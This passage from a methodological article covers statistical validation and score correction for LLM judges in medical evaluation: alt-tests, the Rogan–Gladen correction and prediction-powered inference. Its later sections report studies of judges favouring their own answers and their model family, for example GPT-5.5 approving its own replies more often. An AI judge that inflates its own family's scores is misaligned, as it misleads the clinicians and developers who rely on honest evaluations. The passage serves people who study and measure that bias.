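That makes sense for a study of how people's opinions differ, where an unusually consistent annotator would distort the results. It makes much less sense for a medical judge, because a judge that avoids the experts' careless mistakes will tend to agree with each expert more than the experts agree with one another, and this shouldn't count against it.

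The test's margin is the difference in alpha between two separate groups of human annotators, multiplied by a fraction the researcher chooses. The test therefore needs at least four annotators, and He and colleagues recommend at least 80 items. They found that GPT-4o mini passed on film ratings (p = 0.004) but failed on judging whether politicians' statements were true (p = 0.155).

The second result shows how badly the method can work when people hardly agree. The human group's alpha on the political statements was only 0.098, and the group had 43 members, so replacing one of them made little difference. Random labels lowered alpha only to 0.090, a drop well within the average margin of 0.034. They still failed, but their p-value of 0.092 was closer to passing than GPT-4o mini's. The p-values are also doubtful because the method treats each resample of the same labels as a new observation,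 so running more resamples can lower the p-value without new evidence.

Showing equivalence also requires many cases. *AltRA-Test* includes a two-sided version of its test. In simulations, a judge exactly as reliable as the annotators passed this version only 7% of the time with 100 cases and 52% with 300.

| | Alt-test | *AltRA-Test* | Statistical Turing Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge better than the experts can pass | Yes | Yes | Not if it raises agreement too much |
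| Margin | Fixed, 0.1 to 0.2 | 10% of the experts' disagreement | A fraction of the gap between two human groups |
| Each expert must grade many cases | Yes | No | Yes |
| Advised minimum | 3 experts, 50 to 100 cases | 3 labels per case, 100 cases | 4 annotators, 80 cases |

### The cost in expert labels

A study of 100 cases needs 300 labels, because three experts must label each case. At seven minutes per label, that is 35 hours of expert time. Calling in a third expert only when the first two disagree would take less time, but it won't work here because both tests also need the third label on cases where the first two agree.

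Even 300 labels may not be enough to match the published simulations. The 88% pass rate with 100 cases came from 600 labels, six per case, from which the test drew three at a time. Cutting this to three labels per case lowered the pass rate only slightly with 200 cases, to 96%, but the loss was larger with 100 cases. A team with only three labels per case should therefore plan for closer to 200 cases, which also takes 600 labels, or 70 hours. The 300 cases for an alt-test with a margin of 0.1 would take 900 labels and 105 hours.

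A hospital with only one suitable specialist can use a variant of the alt-test. The specialist grades every case, and so do several less qualified people, such as medical students. The test checks whether the judge matches the specialist as well as the students do, within the margin. The result is useful if students would otherwise do the grading, but it can't show that the judge could replace the specialist. The test is also easy to pass if the students are bad at the task, so the study has to report who they were and how well they did.

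### What a pass doesn't rule out

A pass means that the judge is about as good as the experts on the panel, who may not be very good. In the *AltRA-Test* simulations, a judge that gave random labels never passed when the annotators' alpha was above 0.1. It passed in 6% to 12% of runs when alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62% to 92% when alpha was below 0.05, because replacing a near-random expert with a random judge hardly changes anything. *AltRA-Test* recommends using the test only if alpha is at least 0.2. The four medical experts who compared machine-written summaries had average kappas of 0.04 to 0.24, which would have put them near or below that threshold on every dataset.

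The opposite problem arises when experts agree almost perfectly because nearly all the answers are good. Suppose 95 of 100 answers are good and all three experts grade every answer correctly. A program that accepts everything ties with each expert on 95 cases and loses on five, so each expert's lead is only 0.05. The program passes the alt-test against all three experts, even with a margin of 0.1, though it catches no bad answers. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and suggest weighting the cases so that each label counts equally. The expert's lead then becomes 0.5 and the program fails. But the weighting reduces the effective sample size from 100 to about 19, so the team still needs more bad answers. The resampling test handles this example better because the experts' perfect agreement reduces its margin to zero.

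Neither test can detect mistakes that the judge shares with the experts. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, the ideal judge under the alt-test always gives the panel's majority verdict, even when the majority is wrong. In the earlier example of three experts who had all missed a guideline change, with 100 cases and a margin of 0.1, a judge whose only mistakes came from missing the same change would easily pass, while a flawless judge would probably fail.

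The result also depends on whose labels are in the pool. One of the 20 datasets contained ratings of whether a chatbot's replies were safe, along with the raters' age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when the test drew from all the raters. When the researchers ran it separately for 13 demographic groups, only one model passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx raters. The failures were narrow, and with 13 tests some could be due to chance. But a judge in medicine could similarly match the general practitioners on a panel and not the two cardiologists. Checking this requires at least three labels per case from each group.

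Finally, a judge can pass and still be too lenient on average, so a pass doesn't justify reporting its scores without correction.

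## Correcting a judge's scores with expert labels

A judge that is too lenient reports pass rates that are too high, and having it grade more answers doesn't help, because it keeps making the same kinds of mistakes. A team can correct the pass rate without improving the judge. The expert-labeled validation set shows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, which is enough to estimate the pass rate that experts would have given.

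High agreement with experts doesn't remove the need for correction. If a judge agrees with experts on 90% of a model's answers, its mistakes could all be in the same direction, making the pass rate 10 points too high or too low. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, point out that at this level of agreement, raw scores are certain to rank two models correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 20 points. Leading models often differ by only a few points, and guaranteeing their order would take more than 99% agreement on each model's answers.

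These are worst cases, but smaller biases can also produce false findings. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* simulated studies that used biased judges to compare groups of equal quality. On rating scales, tests of the raw scores produced the most false findings when agreement was around 0.80 to 0.90. For accept-or-reject verdicts, a higher kappa lowered the risk, but at a kappa of 0.81 about 37% of tests still found a difference that didn't exist. A likely reason is that a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias can look statistically significant.

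### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If experts would accept a share *p* of a model's answers, a judge with sensitivity Se and specificity Sp has an average raw pass rate, *q*, of

*q* = Se × *p* + (1 − Sp)(1 − *p*).

Solving this for *p* gives the corrected score:

*p* = (*q* + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The denominator, known as Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts good and bad answers equally often.

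The judge in the 200-answer example has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, so *J* is 0.65. Suppose it passes 90% of one new model's answers and 60% of another's. The corrected scores are (0.90 − 0.30)/0.65, or about 0.92, and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.65, or about 0.46.

| | Raw pass rate | Corrected score | 95% margin from the 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 90% | 92% | ±5 points |
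| Weaker model | 60% | 46% | ±12 points |
| Gap | 30 points | 46 points | ±10 points |

The judge had shrunk a 46-point gap to 30, mainly by passing so many of the weaker model's bad answers.

These margins assume the judge grades an unlimited number of answers, so they reflect only the uncertainty in the correction. Nearly all of the ±12 comes from uncertainty in the judge's specificity, because only 40 of the 200 labelled answers were bad. The margin for the gap is slightly smaller than the margin for the weaker model's score because both models' scores use the same estimates of the judge's error rates, so some of the error cancels out. If the judge grades only 500 of the weaker model's answers, the margin for that model's score grows to about ±14 points.

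### An interval for the corrected score

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the Rogan–Gladen correction and give an interval that includes both sources of uncertainty. The standard error is

√[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀ + *p*² Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁] / *J*,

where *n* is the number of answers the judge grades, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of bad and good answers in the validation set.

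Before using the formula, Lee and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts for both sensitivity and specificity, and about two of each to the count for the pass rate. They also shift the centre of the interval slightly. These adjustments matter most in small validation sets, where a perfect result would otherwise seem to have no uncertainty. In the example, the adjusted interval for the weaker model runs from about 32% to 56%.

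Lee and colleagues describe a case in which about 200 labels, half for good answers and half for bad ones, bring the length of the interval below 0.1. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and it passes 30% of an unlimited supply of answers. Their formula gives a length closer to 0.13, but the bigger problem is that the case is unusually favourable. A judge with this specificity would pass 30% of answers even if they were all bad, so the corrected score is zero, and the formula cuts off the half of the interval that falls below zero. If the same judge passed 50% of answers, the 200 labels would give an interval about 0.21 long.

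The mix of labels can matter as much as their number. Lee and colleagues show that the interval is shortest when, approximately,

*m*₀ / *m*₁ = (1/*q* − 1) × √[(1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)].

For the weaker model, this ratio is 1.6, so about 124 of the 200 labels should be for bad answers. That would reduce the margin from ±12 points to about ±7.5. For the stronger model, the ratio is 0.27, close to the team's current mix of 40 bad and 160 good answers.

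Nobody knows which answers are bad until the experts label them, but the team can choose which model's answers to label. A random sample of 200 answers from the weaker model would include about 108 bad ones, which gives a margin of ±7.8 points. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten good and ten bad answers to get rough error rates for the formula.

### Prediction-powered inference

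If experts label 200 of the weaker model's own answers, the team might do better to ignore the judge and estimate the pass rate as the share of those answers the experts accept. That estimate has a margin of error of ±6.9 points, compared with ±7.8 for the Rogan–Gladen correction.

Correcting a judge's scores with expert labels beats using the labels alone only if the judge is accurate enough. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, Lee and colleagues' results imply that both must be above about 85%. Even at 90%, the correction helps only if the true pass rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on pairwise comparisons from Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

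Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, usually makes better use of the same labels. It measures the judge's average error on the labelled answers and subtracts it from the judge's pass rate on the rest. Suppose the judge passes 60% of the weaker model's unlabelled answers. On the 200 labelled ones, it passes 62% and the experts accept 48%. The judge's pass rate there is 14 points too high, so the corrected score is 60% minus 14 points, or 46%.

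The variance of this estimate is

Var(judge)/*N* + Var(judge − expert)/*n*,

where *N* is the number of unlabelled answers and *n* is the number of labelled ones. Judge verdicts are cheap, so a team can make the first term very small. The second term depends on how much the judge's error varies from one answer to the next. If a judge gave every answer exactly one point too many on a five-point scale, this term would be zero, and a handful of labels would correct its average perfectly.

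A poor judge can still make PPI less precise than expert labels alone. PPI++, a later version, avoids this by choosing how much weight to give the judge:

experts' pass rate on labelled answers + *λ* × (judge's pass rate on unlabelled answers − judge's pass rate on labelled answers).

When *λ* is 1 this is ordinary PPI, and when *λ* is 0 it ignores the judge's scores. For the weaker model the best *λ* is about 0.67, so the corrected score is 48 + 0.67 × (60 − 62), or about 46.7%. The judge scored the labelled answers slightly higher than the rest, so the experts' figure of 48% is probably a little too high.

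| Method, with 200 labels on the weaker model's answers and unlimited judge verdicts | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±7.8 points |
| Expert labels alone | ±6.9 points |
| PPI | ±5.6 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.2 points |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI is at least as precise as Rogan–Gladen in large samples when the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers under test. The difference is greatest for bad judges. In simulations where the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

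Both methods were also tested on Chatbot Arena votes, with people labelling 10% of the comparisons. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide for Rogan–Gladen. PPI++ was clearly more precise, but even its intervals were no narrower than they would have been without the judge. Each test had only 41 to 49 human labels, and a standard interval from those labels alone would have been about 0.25 wide.

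PPI also works directly on numerical scores. Rogan–Gladen can handle a rating scale, but it requires estimates of how often the judge makes each kind of error, such as giving a 4 to an answer that experts would give a 2. Those estimates require enough expert labels at every score level, which is difficult if experts rarely give a 1. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends PPI to search results, where people grade single documents but the final score describes a whole list. The developer of a legal search tool would need this version if lawyers judged one case at a time and the developer wanted to know how many of the top ten results were relevant.

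### When the validation set has a different mix of answers

PPI's advantage disappears if the share of good answers differs between the validation set and the test set. In the original 200 answers, the judge passed 82% and the experts accepted 80%, so PPI would subtract two percentage points from any pass rate. For the two new models, it would give 88% and 58% instead of 92% and 46%, because the judge's two kinds of mistakes nearly cancelled out in the validation set but don't for a weaker model.

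Rogan–Gladen doesn't have this problem because it estimates the judge's two error rates separately. Those rates can stay the same when the share of good answers changes, and if they do, a team can use one validation set for many models. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, PPI was biased when the validation and test sets had different true pass rates, but Rogan–Gladen was not.

PPI++ is the better choice when experts can label a random sample of each model's answers. Rogan–Gladen is useful when they can't, for example because a hospital gets a new version of a product every month. But it assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every version, and experts have to label some new answers to check this.

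Switching to PPI++ doesn't avoid that assumption. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that if a team reuses one model's labels to score another, PPI++ needs a weight of 1/*J* to be unbiased. With this weight, it gives exactly the same estimate as Rogan–Gladen.

### When the judge's error rates differ between models

Suppose the judge's specificity is 0.60 on the weaker model's answers instead of 0.70. Its raw pass rate rises by about 5 points. If the team corrects this with the old specificity, the corrected score is 8 points too high, because the formula divides the extra 5 points by a *J* of 0.65. A judge with a *J* of 0.20 would turn the same 5 points into 27. Fiedler gives the general formula for the error in a model's corrected score:

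[*p* × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − *p*) × (difference in specificity)] / *J*.

Here *p* is the true pass rate of the model being scored, and *J* comes from the model that supplied the labels. Each difference is the judge's rate on the first model minus its rate on the second.

Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. A judge then read their reasoning, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the correct option. The true labels came from the answer key. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

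| Subject | True lead | Raw judge scores | Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels only | PPI++, labels for both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Maths | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | +1.1 |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | +4.4 |

In biology, the correction turned a small lead for Gemma into an apparent 33-point deficit, and the 95% interval of −49 to −19 looked conclusive. The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. With a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, the corrected deficit was 22 points. PPI++ got the direction right, but with Mistral Large its interval of about 6 to 24 points was entirely above the true lead.

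A judge can get the gap between two models right even when both scores are wrong. In the law result, Mistral Large passed 72% of Gemma's answers and 70% of Qwen's, but the true figures were 33% and 31%. Both scores were 39 points too high, so the errors cancelled and the gap was almost exactly right.

These judges had a hard task and no reference answers, and some of their *J* values were below 0.2, so a medical judge with a detailed rubric may do much better. The comparison between methods is still fair, because PPI++ used the same total number of labels as Rogan–Gladen, divided between the two models. A team comparing models should generally divide its labels this way.

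Fiedler also recommends reporting *J* for each model and the difference between the two values, with confidence intervals. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, the team shouldn't share labels between the models. If it includes zero, that is only weak evidence that sharing is safe. In maths, the interval included zero, but the correction still confidently placed Gemma behind the other model when the two were practically tied.

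A judge's error rates can differ between models because it favours its own developer's models or prefers a certain style. In an example with synthetic data from *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, a judge that liked long answers scored a tool's feedback before and after a change that made the feedback plainer and shorter. The raw scores showed no improvement, but correcting them with 15 human labels for each version revealed a gain of 1.4 points out of 25, close to the true gain of 1.5. The judge's ICC with the human labels was 0.83, so an agreement check alone would have missed the problem.

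A judge's error rates can also differ between models when the models are more accurate than the judge. Suppose a judge grades 100 yes/no questions using its own answers as the key, and 80 of those answers are right. Model A gets the same 80 questions right plus 5 others, and model B gets the 80 plus 15 others. The judge marks A's 5 extra correct answers wrong, but it marks A's 15 wrong answers right because they match its own wrong answers. A therefore scores 95 and B scores 85, although their true scores are 85 and 95. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens on yes/no questions when every model correctly answers all the questions the judge gets right.

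### Planning expert ratings in two stages

Teams usually validate a judge, discard the expert ratings and report the judge's scores. Kim instead proposes estimating the expert ratings and using the judge only to make that estimate more precise. The judge first grades every case. Experts then grade a random subset, chosen with probabilities the team sets in advance.

For each case, the method predicts the expert's rating from the judge's score. If an expert has also rated the case, the method adds the difference between the actual and predicted ratings, divided by the case's probability of being selected for expert rating. Statisticians call this a doubly robust estimator because it is valid if either the prediction model or the selection probabilities are right. Here the team knows the selection probabilities, so a bad prediction model makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it.

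The number of expert ratings depends on *R*², the squared correlation between the experts' ratings and the predictions. It is the share of the variation in expert ratings that the judge explains. If the judge grades *N* cases and experts rate a random *n* of them, those *n* ratings are worth

*n* / [1 − *R*²(1 − *n*/*N*)]

expert ratings without a judge. Suppose a team wants the precision of 200 expert ratings, and the judge explains 70% of the variation.

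| Cases the judge grades | Expert ratings needed |
|---|---|
| 200 | 200 |
| 400 | 93 |
| 1,000 | 70 |
| 2,000 | 65 |
| Unlimited | 60 |

The minimum number of expert ratings needed is 200 × (1 − 0.70), or 60. Most of the reduction comes from the first few hundred extra cases, and going from 2,000 to a million would reduce the number by only about five.

The team needs a value for *R*² before the study starts, usually from a pilot. If it plans for 0.70 and the true value is 0.50, the 65 ratings are equivalent to only about 126 ratings instead of 200. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value. The method also treats the experts' ratings as the truth, so it can't correct for unreliable experts.

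A judge may be much better on some criteria than on others. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which weighted kappa between experts and LLMs ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions. Experts should rate a larger share of cases on the criteria where the judge is less reliable. For criteria with equally variable ratings, the best sampling rate is roughly proportional to √(1 − *R*²).

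Suppose there are 500 cases on each of two criteria, with an *R*² of 0.8 on one and 0.3 on the other. Matching the precision of 200 expert ratings takes 94 ratings, 33 on the first criterion and 61 on the second. Kim contrasts this with a split of 150 and 45, which needs 195 ratings for the same precision. But that split puts most of the ratings on the first criterion, where they are needed least, and sampling both criteria equally would take only about 101. Across the designs Kim compared, the best split saved at most 12.9% over equal sampling.

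These totals are for a single average over both criteria. A hospital that wants the precision of 200 ratings on each criterion separately would need about 59 on the first and 159 on the second. Measuring them separately is safer when one criterion is dangerous dosing and the other is tone, because a good average could hide a serious dosing problem.

### How much a judge can save

A judge can multiply the value of expert labels by at most 1/(1 − *R*²). Dorner and colleagues prove this limit for accept-or-reject verdicts and random sampling, and it applies to every unbiased method that uses only the expert labels and the judge's verdicts. They also prove that *R*² is at most 0.5 when the judge's agreement with the true labels is between 50% and the model's pass rate. In that case, a judge can make 100 labels worth at most 200, which saves at most half of the expert work.

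The condition is easy to meet when most of a model's answers are good. If 95% are good, a judge with 94% agreement is less accurate than a program that accepts every answer, which helps explain why the judge's verdicts add little. The table applies this to the judge from the 200-answer example, keeping its sensitivity and specificity the same.

| Answers experts accept | Raw agreement | *R*² | Most that 100 expert labels can be worth |
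|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82.5% | 0.45 | 182 |
| 80% | 90.0% | 0.46 | 185 |
| 95% | 93.8% | 0.27 | 136 |
| 98% | 94.5% | 0.14 | 116 |

As the model being evaluated improves, the judge agrees with experts more often but saves them less time. This is a drawback in medicine, where the models most likely to reach patients should give few bad answers.

Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and on MT-Bench. With accept-or-reject verdicts, judges more than doubled the value of the labels only when leading models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's confidence instead helped a little. Llama 3.1 405B then slightly more than doubled their value when judging the somewhat weaker Llama 3 70B, but not the stronger Claude 3.5. The models date from 2024, but the proof doesn't depend on the generation of model.

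The limit matters less when judging is much easier than answering. A judge with a physician's reference answer may easily spot a wrong dose that it would have recommended itself. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four, but the actual gain can be smaller. In the 200-answer example, the judge makes 20 mistakes and the model gives 40 bad answers, yet adding the judge's scores makes each expert label worth only 1.85 labels.

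*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends an *R*² of at least 0.4 to users of evalstats, its software for analysing judge scores. At that level, the judge makes the expert labels as informative as about 1.5 times as many labels alone. Below 0.2, the paper advises either reporting the expert labels without the judge or improving the judge and testing it on new cases. By this rule, the judge in the example is worth using on a model with 80% good answers but not on one with 98%, even though it agrees with experts more often on the second.

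The same guidance asks for at least 30 human labels for each model or condition, and evalstats won't report corrected results with fewer than 15. If the judge agrees with every label, PPI estimates its error as exactly zero with no uncertainty, which is a problem. The suggested fix is to add two imaginary labelled answers, one that the judge wrongly accepts and one that it wrongly rejects, and to disclose that they were added. With 30 perfect matches, this keeps the correction at zero but gives it a margin of error of about ±9 points.

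## Judges that favour their own model family

A judge's error rates may differ between candidate models because one of them comes from the judge's own developer. Suppose GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, scores an OpenAI candidate higher than its rivals. The candidate's answers may be better, or the judge may favour its own answers (self-preference) or those of any model in its family (family bias). Or the judge may be lenient with every candidate, which looks like favouritism to someone who checks only its scores for the OpenAI model. The table shows made-up percentages of answers that experts and the judge would accept in each situation.

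| Situation | Experts accept: judge's own / same family / other families | Judge accepts: own / same family / other families |
|---|---|---|
| Justified higher score | 88 / 80 / 80 | 88 / 80 / 80 |
| Self-preference | 80 / 80 / 80 | 88 / 80 / 80 |
| Family bias | 80 / 80 / 80 | 88 / 88 / 80 |
| General leniency | 80 / 80 / 80 | 88 / 88 / 88 |

The judge's scores are identical in the first two rows, so distinguishing a justified score from self-preference requires an outside measure of quality, such as expert labels.

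Overall agreement with experts doesn't separate these situations either. Suppose a judge grades 200 answers from its own family and 200 from another, and experts accept 160 in each group. The judge accepts 15 bad answers and rejects 5 good ones from its own family, but accepts 5 bad answers and rejects 15 good ones from the other. It agrees with the experts on 90% of answers in each group, and its overall pass rate matches theirs at 80%. Yet it passes 85% of its own family's answers and 75% of the other family's, although experts accepted the same share of both.

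### Using human scores to control for quality

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use a regression with a separate term for each explanation:

judge's score = *α* + *δ* + *β* × (human score) + *γ* × (own answer) + *λ* × (same family) + *η* + error.

The human score stands for quality, so *β* captures the differences in the judge's scores that quality justifies. The judge's general leniency is *δ*, its self-preference is *γ*, and its bias towards other models in its family is *λ*. The constants *α* and *η* cover the overall level of scores and differences between criteria. Suppose *β* is 0.8, *γ* is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. If two answers both have a human score of 0.5, the judge gives 0.40 to another family's answer and 0.65 to its own.

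Nine models from four families answered 596 general prompts, then judged the answers on up to six criteria. Three trained annotators also scored each answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, and the GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families. Llama and Mistral judges showed no family bias, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down.

The self-preference was small, roughly 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. But most average scores were between 0.90 and 1.0, so a shift of 0.02 could reverse the order of two strong models.

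The method depends on how well the human scores measure quality. Agreement among the annotators was low on average (alpha of 0.28), although all three gave the same score 81% of the time. If noisy human scores miss part of a real difference in quality, the regression can attribute the rest to *γ* or *λ*, and a judge that correctly rates its own answers higher will look biased. To address this, Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human scores with those of LLM judges from another family. The similar results are reassuring, though LLM judges may share preferences that people don't have.

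### Holding the answers fixed and changing the judge

Another approach is to test whether a model's answers do better with a judge from their own family than with other judges. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Judges Matters* with four families of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Models from each family answered 194 prompts, and a judge from each family compared every pair of answers in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. No judge graded its own answers, so the study measures family bias, not self-preference.

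The table shows the share of comparisons each family won, with ties counted as half a win.

| Family | Own-family judge | Average of the other three judges | Difference in points (95% interval) | Simpler comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 (5.0 to 10.2) | 16 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 (5.6 to 11.1) | 6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 (0.7 to 6.0) | 6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 (5.0 to 10.3) | 0 |

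The last column gives a simpler measure that doesn't hold the answers fixed. It is a judge's support for its own family minus its average support for the other families. By this measure, Qwen looks heavily biased and Yi looks fair, although both have a lift of 7.6 points, because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. Across the four families, the measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the strength of the answers.

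A positive lift shows that a judge differs from the other judges, but the judge may still be right. Awuni and colleagues therefore used human verdicts on 248 comparisons to control for answer quality, and the family effect hardly changed. But the two annotators had a kappa of only 0.48, so this control is noisy. The LLM judges also picked a different winner in 55% of cases when the answers swapped places. The study counted these cases as ties, which probably hides some of the family effect.

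One possible reason judges favour their own model family is that they give higher scores to familiar text. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word), so researchers can measure how predictable an answer is to the judge. A typical token in a same-family answer was about twice as probable to the judge as one from another family. When Awuni and colleagues added this likelihood advantage to their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116 in log-odds.

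This doesn't prove that familiarity causes 61% of the bias. Same-family answers might be both more predictable and better in ways the judge correctly values. Adding a variable to this kind of model can also change its coefficients for purely mathematical reasons. Establishing the cause would require an experiment that varies how predictable the answers are without changing their quality.

### Evidence from medicine

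The largest comparison of LLM judges with specialists is *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026). It used 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians. OpenEvidence and three general models answered the questions. In their own specialty, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers on five criteria, including accuracy and clinical utility, without knowing which system wrote each answer. The three general models then judged the same pairs on the same criteria.

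Feng and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure how well each judge's ranking of the four systems matched the specialists'. Four systems form six pairs, so there are 30 pairs across the five criteria. The counts in the last column fit the published figures exactly, assuming that those figures are averages over the criteria and that no systems tied.

| Judge | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the specialists' order, out of 30 |
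|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27 | 19 |
| Jury of models | −0.07 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.20 | 12 |

A random ranking would get about 15 pairs right. The specialists ranked GPT-5.5's answers last on every criterion, but GPT-5.5 as a judge rated them much higher, particularly for accuracy and clinical utility. Self-preference can't fully explain its negative tau, though. Moving one system from last place to first reverses three of the six pairs, which lowers a perfect tau of 1 to 0. For tau to fall below 0, GPT-5.5 must also have disagreed with the specialists about the order of the other systems.

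Answer length may also explain part of the gap. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and specialists favoured it on accuracy much less when its answer was shorter than when it was longer. A judge that doesn't penalise short answers would rank GPT-5.5 higher than the specialists did, even without self-preference.

These correlations are rough, since they cover only four systems and the study gives no intervals for them. The specialists rated Claude and Gemini almost equally for accuracy, so a judge could rank them in the opposite order by chance. The judges also used minimal reasoning and might do better with a more careful setup. OpenEvidence collected the data and paid the physicians, although the researchers had no affiliation with the company and analysed the results without knowing which system was which. Only 1.2% of the physicians OpenEvidence contacted completed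 the survey.

Newer models showed the same tendency on the same 620 questions. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from four families answer every question and then rank all eight answers. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). All eight judges did this, by amounts ranging from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

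The judges favoured their own model family even though they didn't know who wrote the answers. When the researchers revealed the names on 200 of the questions, this effect shrank by about 0.09 places. The effect was just as large without a scoring rubric as with one. Hiding names and writing explicit criteria are still sensible, but neither fixes this problem.

Judges seem to favour answers from their sibling, the other model in their family, almost as much as their own. Judges from the same family as the answer's author, including the author itself, ranked the answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. If *s* is the lift from the judge that wrote the answer and *f* is the lift from its sibling, both measured against other families, then (*s* + *f*)/2 = 1.27. The earlier figure of 1.22 compares the judge that wrote the answer with seven others, one of which is its sibling,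 so *s* − *f*/7 = 1.22. Solving the two equations gives about 1.4 places for a judge's own answer and 1.2 for its sibling's. A team that avoids self-judging by using a different model from the same developer would therefore avoid little of the bias.

Whether a judge appears to favour its own answers depends heavily on the measure. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. It probably scored all answers strictly, but its own less so. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99% of its competitors, but the other judges also considered that answer the best, so we can infer little about bias from this figure alone.

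Each judge in this study scores its own answers higher than other judges do. The physician review isn't finished, so we don't yet know which of them is closer to a physician's opinion.

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) separates general leniency from favouritism. Afrasyab took 50 conversations from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading rubrics, and deleted the second half of the user's last message. Four models replied to each conversation, and judges from the same four developers decided whether each reply acknowledged that information was missing, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a question. Afrasyab, who is a physician, and two independent clinicians graded 50 of the 200 replies. The table compares the judges with the independent clinicians, who approved 52% and 70% of those 50 replies.

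| Judge | Replies approved | Minus the stricter clinician, in points (95% interval) | Minus the more lenient clinician, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | +32 (18 to 46) | +14 (4 to 26) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | +28 (13 to 42) | +10 (−2 to 22) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | +20 (6 to 35) | +2 (−13 to 18) |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | +14 (2 to 27) | −4 (−18 to 9) |

All four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than both. The clinicians agreed on just 74% of the replies. One may have wanted the model to ask questions before advising, while the other may have accepted cautious advice. Both positions are defensible. Some shortened messages also still contained enough information for an answer.

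GPT-5.5's leniency explains part of its apparent favouritism. On all 200 replies, it approved 86% of its own, while the other judges approved 70% of them on average, a gap of 16 points. But it was also about 5 points more lenient than the other judges on other models' replies, which leaves about 11 points for self-preference. The 95% interval for GPT-5.5's effect includes zero. Across all four developers, the effect was positive, with a p-value of 1/24, or about 0.04. That was the lowest value possible, because the test used all 24 ways of pairing judges with models.

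The effect was still large enough to change GPT-5.5's ranking. It answered too confidently in 14% of cases by its own verdicts, the second-best result, but in 30% by the other judges' verdicts, which put it behind Grok. Because the study included only one model per developer, it can't distinguish self-preference from family bias.

Some judges favour models from their own family, but others are harder on them. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a ratio on HealthBench that is above 1 when a judge gives models from its own family too much credit compared with other models. The ratio was 1.02 to 1.22 for three Gemma judges, 1.00 and 1.05 for two Qwen judges, and 0.78 and 0.72 for two Llama judges, which were therefore harder on their own family. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp,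 Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), which used physician labels, found that bias mostly favoured the judge's own family but was reversed in two cases. A shared developer is therefore a reason to test for bias, but it is not enough to predict the size or direction of that bias.

### Why another family or a jury helps only in part

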